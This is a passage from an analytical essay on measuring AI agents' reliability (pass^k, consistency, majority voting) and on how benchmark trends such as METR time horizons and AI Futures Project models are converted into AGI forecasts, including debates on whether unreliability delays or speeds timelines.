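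The figures without feedback are generous because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right. A user who couldn't identify the right submission would not benefit. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers, so the stricter rule made no difference.

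Majority voting can improve reliability without a checker, but it needs errors that differ from run to run. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with three runs and 94% with five. If all the runs make the same mistake, voting returns that mistake. Even when runs are independent, a majority vote of three lowers accuracy from 40% to 35% if the agent's wrong answers agree.

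*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), an analysis of 8,000 runs, suggests that disagreement between runs can warn a user that an answer may be wrong. Agents were right on 82% to 87% of the tasks that they approached in at most two different ways, but on only 41% to 65% of those that they approached in four or more. However, consistent answers were often wrong too. Of 61 cases where a model handled a hard task consistently, 52 were marked wrong. Similarly, in Sinha and colleagues' addition task, majority voting only marginally lengthened the sequences that models could complete.

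Checking and retrying have already made some systems more reliable than they are in a single run. The gain is largest for work like programming, where tests can expose many errors, and uncertain for work that only an expert can judge. Checking and retrying also take time and money, and an agent can't retry an action such as sending a payment.

### Have developers neglected reliability?

If developers have concentrated on average scores, they may have missed easy gains in reliability. Raising success on a task from 50% to 60% adds as much to an average score as raising it from 90% to 100%. Under pass^4, which counts a task as solved only if all four attempts succeed, the first improvement adds 7 points and the second adds 34. Developers that switched from targeting average scores to targeting pass^4 would have a much stronger reason to perfect tasks that their models usually complete.

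Rabanser and colleagues think the uneven progress across their measures supports this idea, and suggest that the clear gains in calibration and safety came from deliberate work by developers. This evidence is indirect, since consistency could also lag because it is harder to improve. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so greater scale alone may not be enough to improve consistency.

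Developers also have commercial reasons to care about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. If consistency remains poor even though customers want it, further gains may not be easy to achieve.

Training on checkable tasks does not automatically close the gap between single-attempt and repeated success. *LOGIGEN* (2026) generates such tasks for agents and uses them for training. One of the resulting models succeeded in 81.6% of single attempts at τ²-bench's retail customer-service tasks, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 56.1% of the tasks. That figure would have been about 44% if the model had the same chance of success on every task, but there are still many tasks it completes only some of the time.

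Sinha and colleagues' results for reasoning models are more encouraging, because training appears to have removed one cause of repeated errors even though it was not specifically aimed at consistency. Further improvement is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that a large gain would be easy to achieve. Forecasters should widen their uncertainty to allow for neglected optimisation rather than count it as progress that has already occurred.

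### Why consistency scores can stay flat

Flat consistency scores seem to contradict the evidence of falling failure rates, but both can be true. Take the benchmark whose tasks are spread evenly in difficulty from −6 to +6, and a model whose ability rises from −2 to +2. By the item-response formula, its chance of success rises on every task:

| Measure | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
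| Accuracy | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| pass^2 | 25% | 42% | 58% |

The model nearly always completes some tasks it used to complete only sometimes, which raises outcome consistency, and sometimes completes some tasks it never used to complete, which lowers it. These changes cancel out, so the consistency score hardly moves even though the chance of succeeding twice in a row more than doubles. A flat consistency score is therefore weak evidence that reliability on any particular task has stalled.

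The example doesn't explain all of Rabanser and colleagues' findings. It doesn't account for why agents remain poor at recognising their own failures on GAIA, or why some still fail when a request is reworded.

### Rerunning the same tasks on successive models

The best way to settle the question is to run the same tasks many times on each new model. McFadyen and colleagues have come closest to doing this. They tested three generations each of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same harness and budgets. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without. The researchers also added earlier data on cybersecurity tasks from a partly different set of models.

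The researchers measured separately which tasks a model could do, defined as those it solved in at least two runs, and how often it solved them. Newer models could do more tasks on all six benchmarks. On every benchmark except HealthBench, they also succeeded more often on the tasks they could do. The comparison accounted for task difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the result. This is the strongest evidence that average scores have risen partly because models have become more reliable, and not only because they can do new tasks.

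However, the gain is in a lenient kind of reliability. A run counted as successful if the model submitted a correct answer at any point, with a very large budget and often after being told that its earlier answers were wrong. This measure suits work with a dependable checker, but is a weaker guide to whether the first answer a customer receives will be right. Newer models tended to benefit less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. This suggests they may get more answers right the first time, though the trend is based on only six models.

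Splitting a fixed budget among ten separate runs also helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks where the team tried it. If newer models repeated their successes more often, extra runs would add less. But each of the ten runs received only a tenth of the budget, so the result could also mean that newer models make better use of one long run.

A decisive test would need private tasks with checked answers, because later models may have seen public ones in training. Evaluators would keep the harness and budget fixed and grade only the agent's final answer. They would use one set of runs to select tasks that the oldest model could already do, and a separate set to measure its reliability on them. If they used the same runs for both, lucky successes would make the old model look too reliable and hide part of any later gain.

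Running each of 50 tasks 20 times would produce about 20 failures at a failure rate of 2% and about 5 at a rate of 0.5%. This would be enough to reveal an improvement that large unless the failures were concentrated in a few tasks. If the odds of failure on old tasks kept falling by a factor of 1.5 to 2 with each doubling of the time horizon, as logistic curves with b between 0.585 and 1 predict, reliability would be keeping pace with capability. If the failure rate levelled off, agents' success rates would have a ceiling, like the one METR tried in a version of its curve, and longer horizons would not raise it.

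## How benchmark trends are turned into AGI dates

The simplest way to turn a benchmark trend into a date is to count doublings, as Kwa and colleagues did for month-long software tasks. If the best model has a time horizon of h, the horizon doubles every D days, and a forecaster picks a longer horizon H to represent the milestone, the wait in days is

D × log2(H/h)

### Counting doublings to a work-year

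Suppose the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the most METR's tasks could measure reliably. The model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 7.0 doublings from 16 hours and 9.3 from 3.1 hours.

METR's doubling time depends on the starting year. METR calculated 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

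Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's chart in November 2026 after adding much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months (110 days). The table treats Astra's result as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | 89 days | 110 days | 131 days | 196 days |
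|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Mythos Preview, 3.1 hours at 80% | 9.3 | 2.3 years | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours at 50% | 5.6 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. Extrapolating from either model's 50% row at 89 days per doubling gives a time horizon of one work-year around the end of 2027. This agreement is only a weak check on the trend, because the 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview was a lower bound and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

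The doubling time again has the largest effect. In the first row, lengthening it from 89 to 196 days adds two years, while requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 7 to 15 months. The fastest rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, which would add almost five months to the first row.

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 11 months of progress at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest. METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% row is not independent evidence.

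Every row assumes a constant doubling time. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data could move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. But some of the accelerating trends that Moss fitted to recent models matched the data about as well as an exponential and gave earlier dates.

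*METR Time Horizons*, an online post, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets, because developers could then expand this training only about as fast as their total budgets. Even so, the post gives a median of three years to AGI. METR's figures had not shown the slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year.

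The table also relies on the assumption that each doubling is about equally hard, but Fithian found that this doesn't hold between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only 5 of them, so the scale is least certain where the extrapolation begins.

The least secure assumption is that a 2,000-hour horizon, or one work-year, amounts to AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects that METR's original study provided little information about AI that could replace most workers, although many readers took it to predict AGI within five years. The 2,000-hour bar could be too low, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work. It could also be too high, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an AI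 could do a year's work in a job made up of short tasks long before its horizon reached a year.

Naam estimates how much a forecast's starting point would change if it were based on real work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons he derives from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's internal ones. Starting from the companies' figures would add five or more doublings, delaying the forecast date by about 15 months at the fastest doubling rate and almost three years at the slowest. The delay would be longer if the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is growing, as Naam argues.

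### Benchmarks and gaps

Forecasters who extend a time-horizon trend must choose an H that accounts for everything the benchmark leaves out. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development, uses a "benchmarks and gaps" method that estimates these omissions separately.

The forecasters began with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores to predict when AI would match the best human results. They then listed what such an AI would still need to replace an AI company's programmers. It would have to handle longer projects and more complex codebases, work without a score to guide it, manage several related projects, and learn skills specific to frontier AI development. It would also have to be cheap and fast enough. They estimated how long each gap would take to close, allowing for AI speeding up the research.

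If the benchmark saturates in one year and six gaps then take four months each to close, the milestone is three years away. A six-month delay in saturation would delay the milestone by six months, while doubling the time needed to close each gap would delay it by two years. Most of the forecast therefore depends on the forecasters' judgement of the gaps, for which they have much less data than for the benchmark.

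The gaps might also overlap. If AI closed all six at the same time, the milestone would be only 16 months away. But a gap that nobody thought of would make the forecast too early. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his own median for a "superhuman coder" at 2030, later than the December 2028 given by the team's timelines model, partly to allow for such unknowns.

### The AI Futures Project's model

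The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) introduced a new model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in software. It projects how fast effective compute will grow, accounting for AI's contribution to AI research. A forecaster chooses a horizon and a success rate to represent an automated coder, and the model converts them to the effective compute such a coder would need.

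Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, originally required an 80% horizon of three years. After the release of Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the requirement to one year because the model had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Besides lowering the requirement, the group switched to METR's new task suite, added new models, and shortened its estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimate went from 5.5 months to 4. The update does not separate the effects of these changes, but counting doublings gives a rough size for two of them. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or 6 to 9 months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, the shorter doubling time removes another 16 to 18 months.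 The ranges reflect which change is applied first. The total is more than the roughly 18 months by which his median moved, probably in part because this calculation leaves out the acceleration that the model already assumed.

By August, the AI Futures Project saw "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons this way. It was unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much horizon growth would accelerate. The group added two alternatives to the model, one based on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers) and the other on revenue.

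Uplift has a value of 1 when AI gives no help, so the group assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, U at the milestone, and the excess doubles every T months, the wait in months is

T × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

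The estimate of current uplift matters more. METR's study of developers suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks selection effects biased its figures downward. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 lengthens the wait to 33 months. Uplift gives forecasts a clearer endpoint than time horizons do, but relies on a much less certain measurement of current AI capability.

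The revenue method fits leading AI companies' revenue to their ECI scores and requires a guess at how much a company with an automated coder would earn. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the methods feed into the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate forecasters would be. The group also acknowledges that it might have subconsciously preferred parameters that confirmed its existing views.

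### The November 2026 update

The group's latest forecast is much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

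Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, this had less than a 4% chance.

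They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
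| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The February 2027 forecast comes from combinations of parameters that the group had considered unlikely. Discarding runs that don't match the evidence makes sense if the model's structure is sound, but a surprise this large is also evidence that the structure may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

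Problems with the benchmarks behind METR's estimate also affect the update. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

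If the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries that some people are overreacting to the report.

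This was the group's second large revision in a year. Its December 2025 model had put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, and The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. An important reason for the delay was that the group now expected AI to help less with AI research before coding was fully automated. The group then moved its forecasts earlier again because of evidence that AI was helping more than expected. Much of the movement in both directions therefore came from assumptions about how much AI helps with AI research rather than from METR's time-horizon trend.

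### What the forecast question counts as AGI

A forecast question also selects tasks when it defines AGI. The forecasting website Metaculus asks when a single "weakly general" AI system will be able to pass four tests:

- convince judges in a typed conversation that it is human
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
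- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game, after less than 100 hours of play.

An AI could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Another Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", uses harder tests, including assembling a model car and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as an AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses a much more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The date then depends on the occupation where AI reaches this level last, so strong results in programming and mathematics alone can't bring it forward.

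| Milestone | Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AGI by FRI's definition | Experts, April and May 2026 | 2050 |
| AGI by FRI's definition | Superforecasters, April and May 2026 | 2047 |

Forecasts for the easiest and hardest definitions of AGI are about two decades apart. FRI's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical panelist thought 80% likely. A median of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by that year, and an unconditional median would be later.

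The definitions explain only part of the gap, because different people answered the questions. The four-year difference between Metaculus's own two medians is a better guide to how much the definition alone can matter, since both come from crowds of similar size on the same site. However, both Metaculus questions are easier than FRI's.

Even for one definition of AGI, a median doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's forecast, made before the November update, of when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Two people with medians eight years apart can therefore consider most of the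 same dates plausible.

### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. FRI concluded in 2026 that recent scores suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own from FRI's panel:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
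|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

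Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were already higher than most. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath in June 2026 raised scores, so it may account for some of the 94%. But it can't explain why Todd's forecast was too low, because the best score had passed Todd's end-of-2026 figure a year early, before the correction.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, even though superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks the leaders' predictions would have been fairly accurate if readers had taken "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

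He attributes his errors partly to doubt in early 2025 about whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the slower one before it. The misses are therefore not independent. If the fast trend's continuation explains most of them, five forecasts that were too low are weaker evidence that the next one will be too low than five unrelated misses would be.

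The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasts of the wider economy did better. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

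### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made dated predictions about many quantities, so the speed of actual progress can be compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found an overall pace of about 0.65, which they later raised to 0.75.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 0.58 to 0.66, while the individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They considered the category averages more informative. The August update gave 0.7 to 0.9, but by then the group had dropped its older benchmark predictions from the evaluation.

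Second Thoughts objects that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift is much more central to the scenario, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's group itself estimated it at only 17% of the predicted value. The group can cite revenue in reply. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion.

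In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Research may have accelerated that much within a year, but the group has revised its estimates of past uplift, and the earlier figures relied heavily on judgement. Because these measurements are so uncertain, a grade for uplift is weak evidence of whether the scenario is on course.

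### Can benchmark forecasts vindicate AGI forecasts?

An AGI forecast based on benchmarks combines the claim that scores will keep rising at a certain rate with the claim that a certain score will mean AI can do the work expected of AGI. Accurate predictions of benchmark scores support the first claim but barely test the second.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that benchmark gains carry over to AI research. If FrontierMath was 80% likely to saturate whether or not they do, its saturation leaves that estimate unchanged. But suppose revenue growth as fast as Anthropic's was 60% likely if gains carry over and 40% likely if they don't. Seeing that growth would raise the estimate to 60%.

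Mathematics offers some evidence for the second claim. Todd expected a larger gap between solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and finding new insights, but AI solved many open problems within weeks of mastering the benchmark. This supports the idea that benchmark gains carry over to new problems in a field where others can check the results, and reinforcement learning works best in such fields.

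The evidence is less favourable for work that depends on judgement. In METR's November tests, models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. A forecaster could have correctly predicted every horizon on METR's original chart and still been wrong about both results.

Over these 18 months, most people who extrapolated from benchmarks were too cautious, which weakens the common objection that they tend to be too optimistic. To test the rest of the argument, forecasters would have to predict results that benchmark scores do not already imply, such as the date when METR's staff first judge an AI-designed evaluation useful.

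## Whether persistent unreliability should lengthen or shorten timelines

AI agents still fail unpredictably, and forecasters draw opposite conclusions from this. Some expect unreliability to delay AGI by years, because employers gain little from handing over work they then have to check. Others argue that agents can do much of the work of AI research without being reliable, so progress could speed up before anyone solves the problem.

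### The case for longer timelines

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, which alarmed many people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that success half the time is a low and arbitrary bar. He considers reliability the main problem of generative AI, and a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it. METR's tasks were too easy for Mythos only at that level, and they would still be a hard test of 80% or 95% success. He adds that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether time horizons at those levels will keep rising.

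Marcus gives no date for AGI, but curves fitted to METR's data allow a rough estimate of the delay. If a milestone requires 99% success instead of 50%, the 50% horizon has to grow about 70-fold under a constant hazard, or about 2,600-fold under the flat logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5, which means 6 or 11 extra doublings. The delay would be 1.8 or 3.4 years at 110 days per doubling, and 3.3 or 6.1 years at 196 days. Delays of decades would require 99% horizons to grow much more slowly than 50% horizons. The missing data are therefore a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it by any particular number of years.

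High reliability matters in ordinary software because failures compound. A tool that works 90% of the time seems good to someone who runs it by hand, but a script that chains ten such tools finishes without a failure only 35% of the time. If each tool works 99% of the time, the script finishes 90% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 99% of the time. Programmers find the last few percentage points hard to gain because the remaining failures have many unrelated causes.

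How much these failures matter depends on whether the tool reports them. If it stops with an error message on a tenth of its jobs, a person can do those by hand and still save most of the work. If it returns a plausible wrong answer instead, someone has to check every job. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are poor at recognising their own failures, which suggests that unreported failures are common.

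Errors also matter less in some kinds of work than in others. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says he finds agents that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because the shopping agents' mistakes are costlier. He wants researchers to measure reliability separately from capability, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues have since done. He had seen no sign that more computing power could make agents reliable without new ideas.

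### The comparison with self-driving cars

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the experience had made him unimpressed by demonstrations (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986, and a Waymo car gave Karpathy a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, but he thinks self-driving is still far from finished.

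Andrej Karpathy calls the work of turning a demonstration into a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. In his five years at Tesla, the team gained two or three nines. He expects similarly slow progress wherever mistakes can do serious harm, including in software that companies depend on, where one error can expose millions of people's personal data.

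METR's logistic curve also implies that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of progress. If each doubling of the time horizon divides the odds of failure on a given task by 1.5 to 2, cutting those odds tenfold takes 3.3 to 5.7 doublings, or 1 to 1.7 years at 110 days per doubling. At that rate, an agent that now succeeds on 90% of some set of tasks would reach 99.9% in about two to three and a half years. This is somewhat faster than Tesla's pace, but it assumes that the curve holds at success rates where nobody has tested it.

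Patel objected to the comparison because much of the effort in self-driving went into perception and common sense, which language models already have to some degree. Applying them to a new job might therefore be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. He added that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software is much easier to change than anything physical, but he doubted that models already have as much of these abilities as Patel suggested. He also noted that remote workers still help driverless cars, so some of the human labour has only moved out of sight.

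Karpathy's estimate of a decade reflects both the unreliability of agents and abilities he thinks they lack, such as remembering what a user has taught them. He described the number as an intuition from about 15 years in the field. Fortune (2025) reported that he was also reacting against companies he thought were exaggerating what their agents could do. The comparison is a good reason to expect delays where errors have serious consequences, but weak evidence for ten years in particular.

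### The case for shorter timelines

Some forecasters reply that agents don't have to avoid mistakes if they can correct them. In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Habryka, Cotra and colleagues debated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

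Kokotajlo argued that a large group of agents could make progress as long as it noticed and recovered from enough of its errors. Cotra agreed that future systems would still make errors but would cope with them. They disagreed about whether agents would learn to do this well enough within four years.

Ryan Greenblatt has developed the argument furthest, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). He considers software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. An agent can write tests for such a task and keep changing its program until the results improve. A bad decision wastes some time, but the agent can find it through the tests and try something else.

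Greenblatt estimated that public models in March 2026, given a good harness, had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, whereas he had expected it to be about 4 times. He also tried agents on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code was poor and they tended to stop too early.

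Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, mainly because of these results and the unexpectedly strong models behind them. But he expected that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks and a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A 50% horizon of one working year and a 90% horizon of one working day would differ by a factor of 250, compared with about 7 under a constant hazard. His forecast therefore supports Marcus's warning about inferring reliability from a 50% horizon, even though he uses the same systems as evidence for shorter timelines.

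Greenblatt also acknowledges that most AI research either requires expensive experiments or depends on judgement about what to try and how to interpret results. He expects agents that are excellent only at checkable tasks to speed up research moderately before something else holds it back. On an AI research problem where people had already found most of the easy improvements, his agents made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas and spent much of their time on small adjustments.

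A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers another explanation for the agents' success, which is that these projects are easy to divide among many workers who know little about the whole. Agents might therefore do much worse on long projects that people can't divide that way. The commenter still accepts that recent progress is evidence for shorter timelines.

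According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, other researchers often argue that the same gap between easily checked and hard-to-check work means an AI research intern is further away. Both conclusions can be right, because agents may automate engineering sooner than expected and still take a long time to develop research judgement.

### Would fixing reliability release a sudden gain?

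Another argument for shorter timelines is that systems already useful despite their lapses may need only one more improvement to become AGI. Kokotajlo made a weaker version of this argument in the 2023 debate. He expected the first AGI to be clumsy, with plenty of room to improve by fixing its faults. The stronger claim, that one fix would turn current systems into AGI, seems to have no named proponent. It would require the remaining failures to share a cause, but in Karpathy's experience they had many separate causes.

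A related argument concerns the low use of AI outside programming. Cotra said that since 2020 she had repeatedly overestimated how much economic value impressive abilities would produce. Kokotajlo replied that companies need time to fix problems and find a market, so slow sales don't show that the systems lack the ability. He expected AI companies to use AI systems as engineers long before the rest of the economy did. If this speeds up their research, low adoption elsewhere is weak evidence of how close AGI is.

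Kokotajlo's explanation is about turning models into products. The claim that a gain in reliability would cause a sudden rise in use also seems to have no named proponent, but it is plausible for a single job. If an agent makes hidden errors in 10% of 1,000 documents, a reviewer has to read all 1,000 to find them. If the rate fell to 0.5%, the agent might make fewer errors than the staff do, and the company could stop reviewing its work. But different jobs across an economy would reach that point at different times, so total use might still rise gradually.

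### The missing personal assistants

In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Cotra reviewed her side of the debate. She had expected a product that could shop and book flights and restaurants well enough that she would use it, and she had expected it to arrive before AI could do coding tasks of an hour or more. Instead, AI progressed almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks of a few hours, and agents remained useless to her.

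Cotra reasoned that working assistants in 2024 would have been evidence for shorter timelines, so their absence must be at least some evidence for longer ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how strongly a forecaster believed that useful assistants had to come before superintelligence. Many people believe superintelligence by 2027 would have required useful assistants by 2024. Kokotajlo hardly believed this, and Cotra placed herself in between.

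For example, suppose one forecaster thought assistants were 80% likely to arrive by 2024 if AGI was near and 40% likely if it was far off. Their absence was then 20% likely if AGI was near and 60% likely if it was far off, a ratio of three to one. If this forecaster started at even odds, they should now think there is a 75% chance that AGI is far off. Another forecaster who also started at even odds, but thought assistants were 30% likely if AGI was near and 25% likely if it was far off, should move only from 50% to 52%.

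Cotra shortened her timelines because the faster coding progress outweighed the lack of assistants. She said her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if the assistants had arrived too. Her later forecasts of coding progress also proved cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she recalls predicting a median of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by May.

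### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that unreliability is a separate obstacle that greater scale doesn't remove and that reliability is a by-product of scale. If the expected date of AGI is 2040 in the first case and 2030 in the second, the forecaster's overall expected date is 2035.

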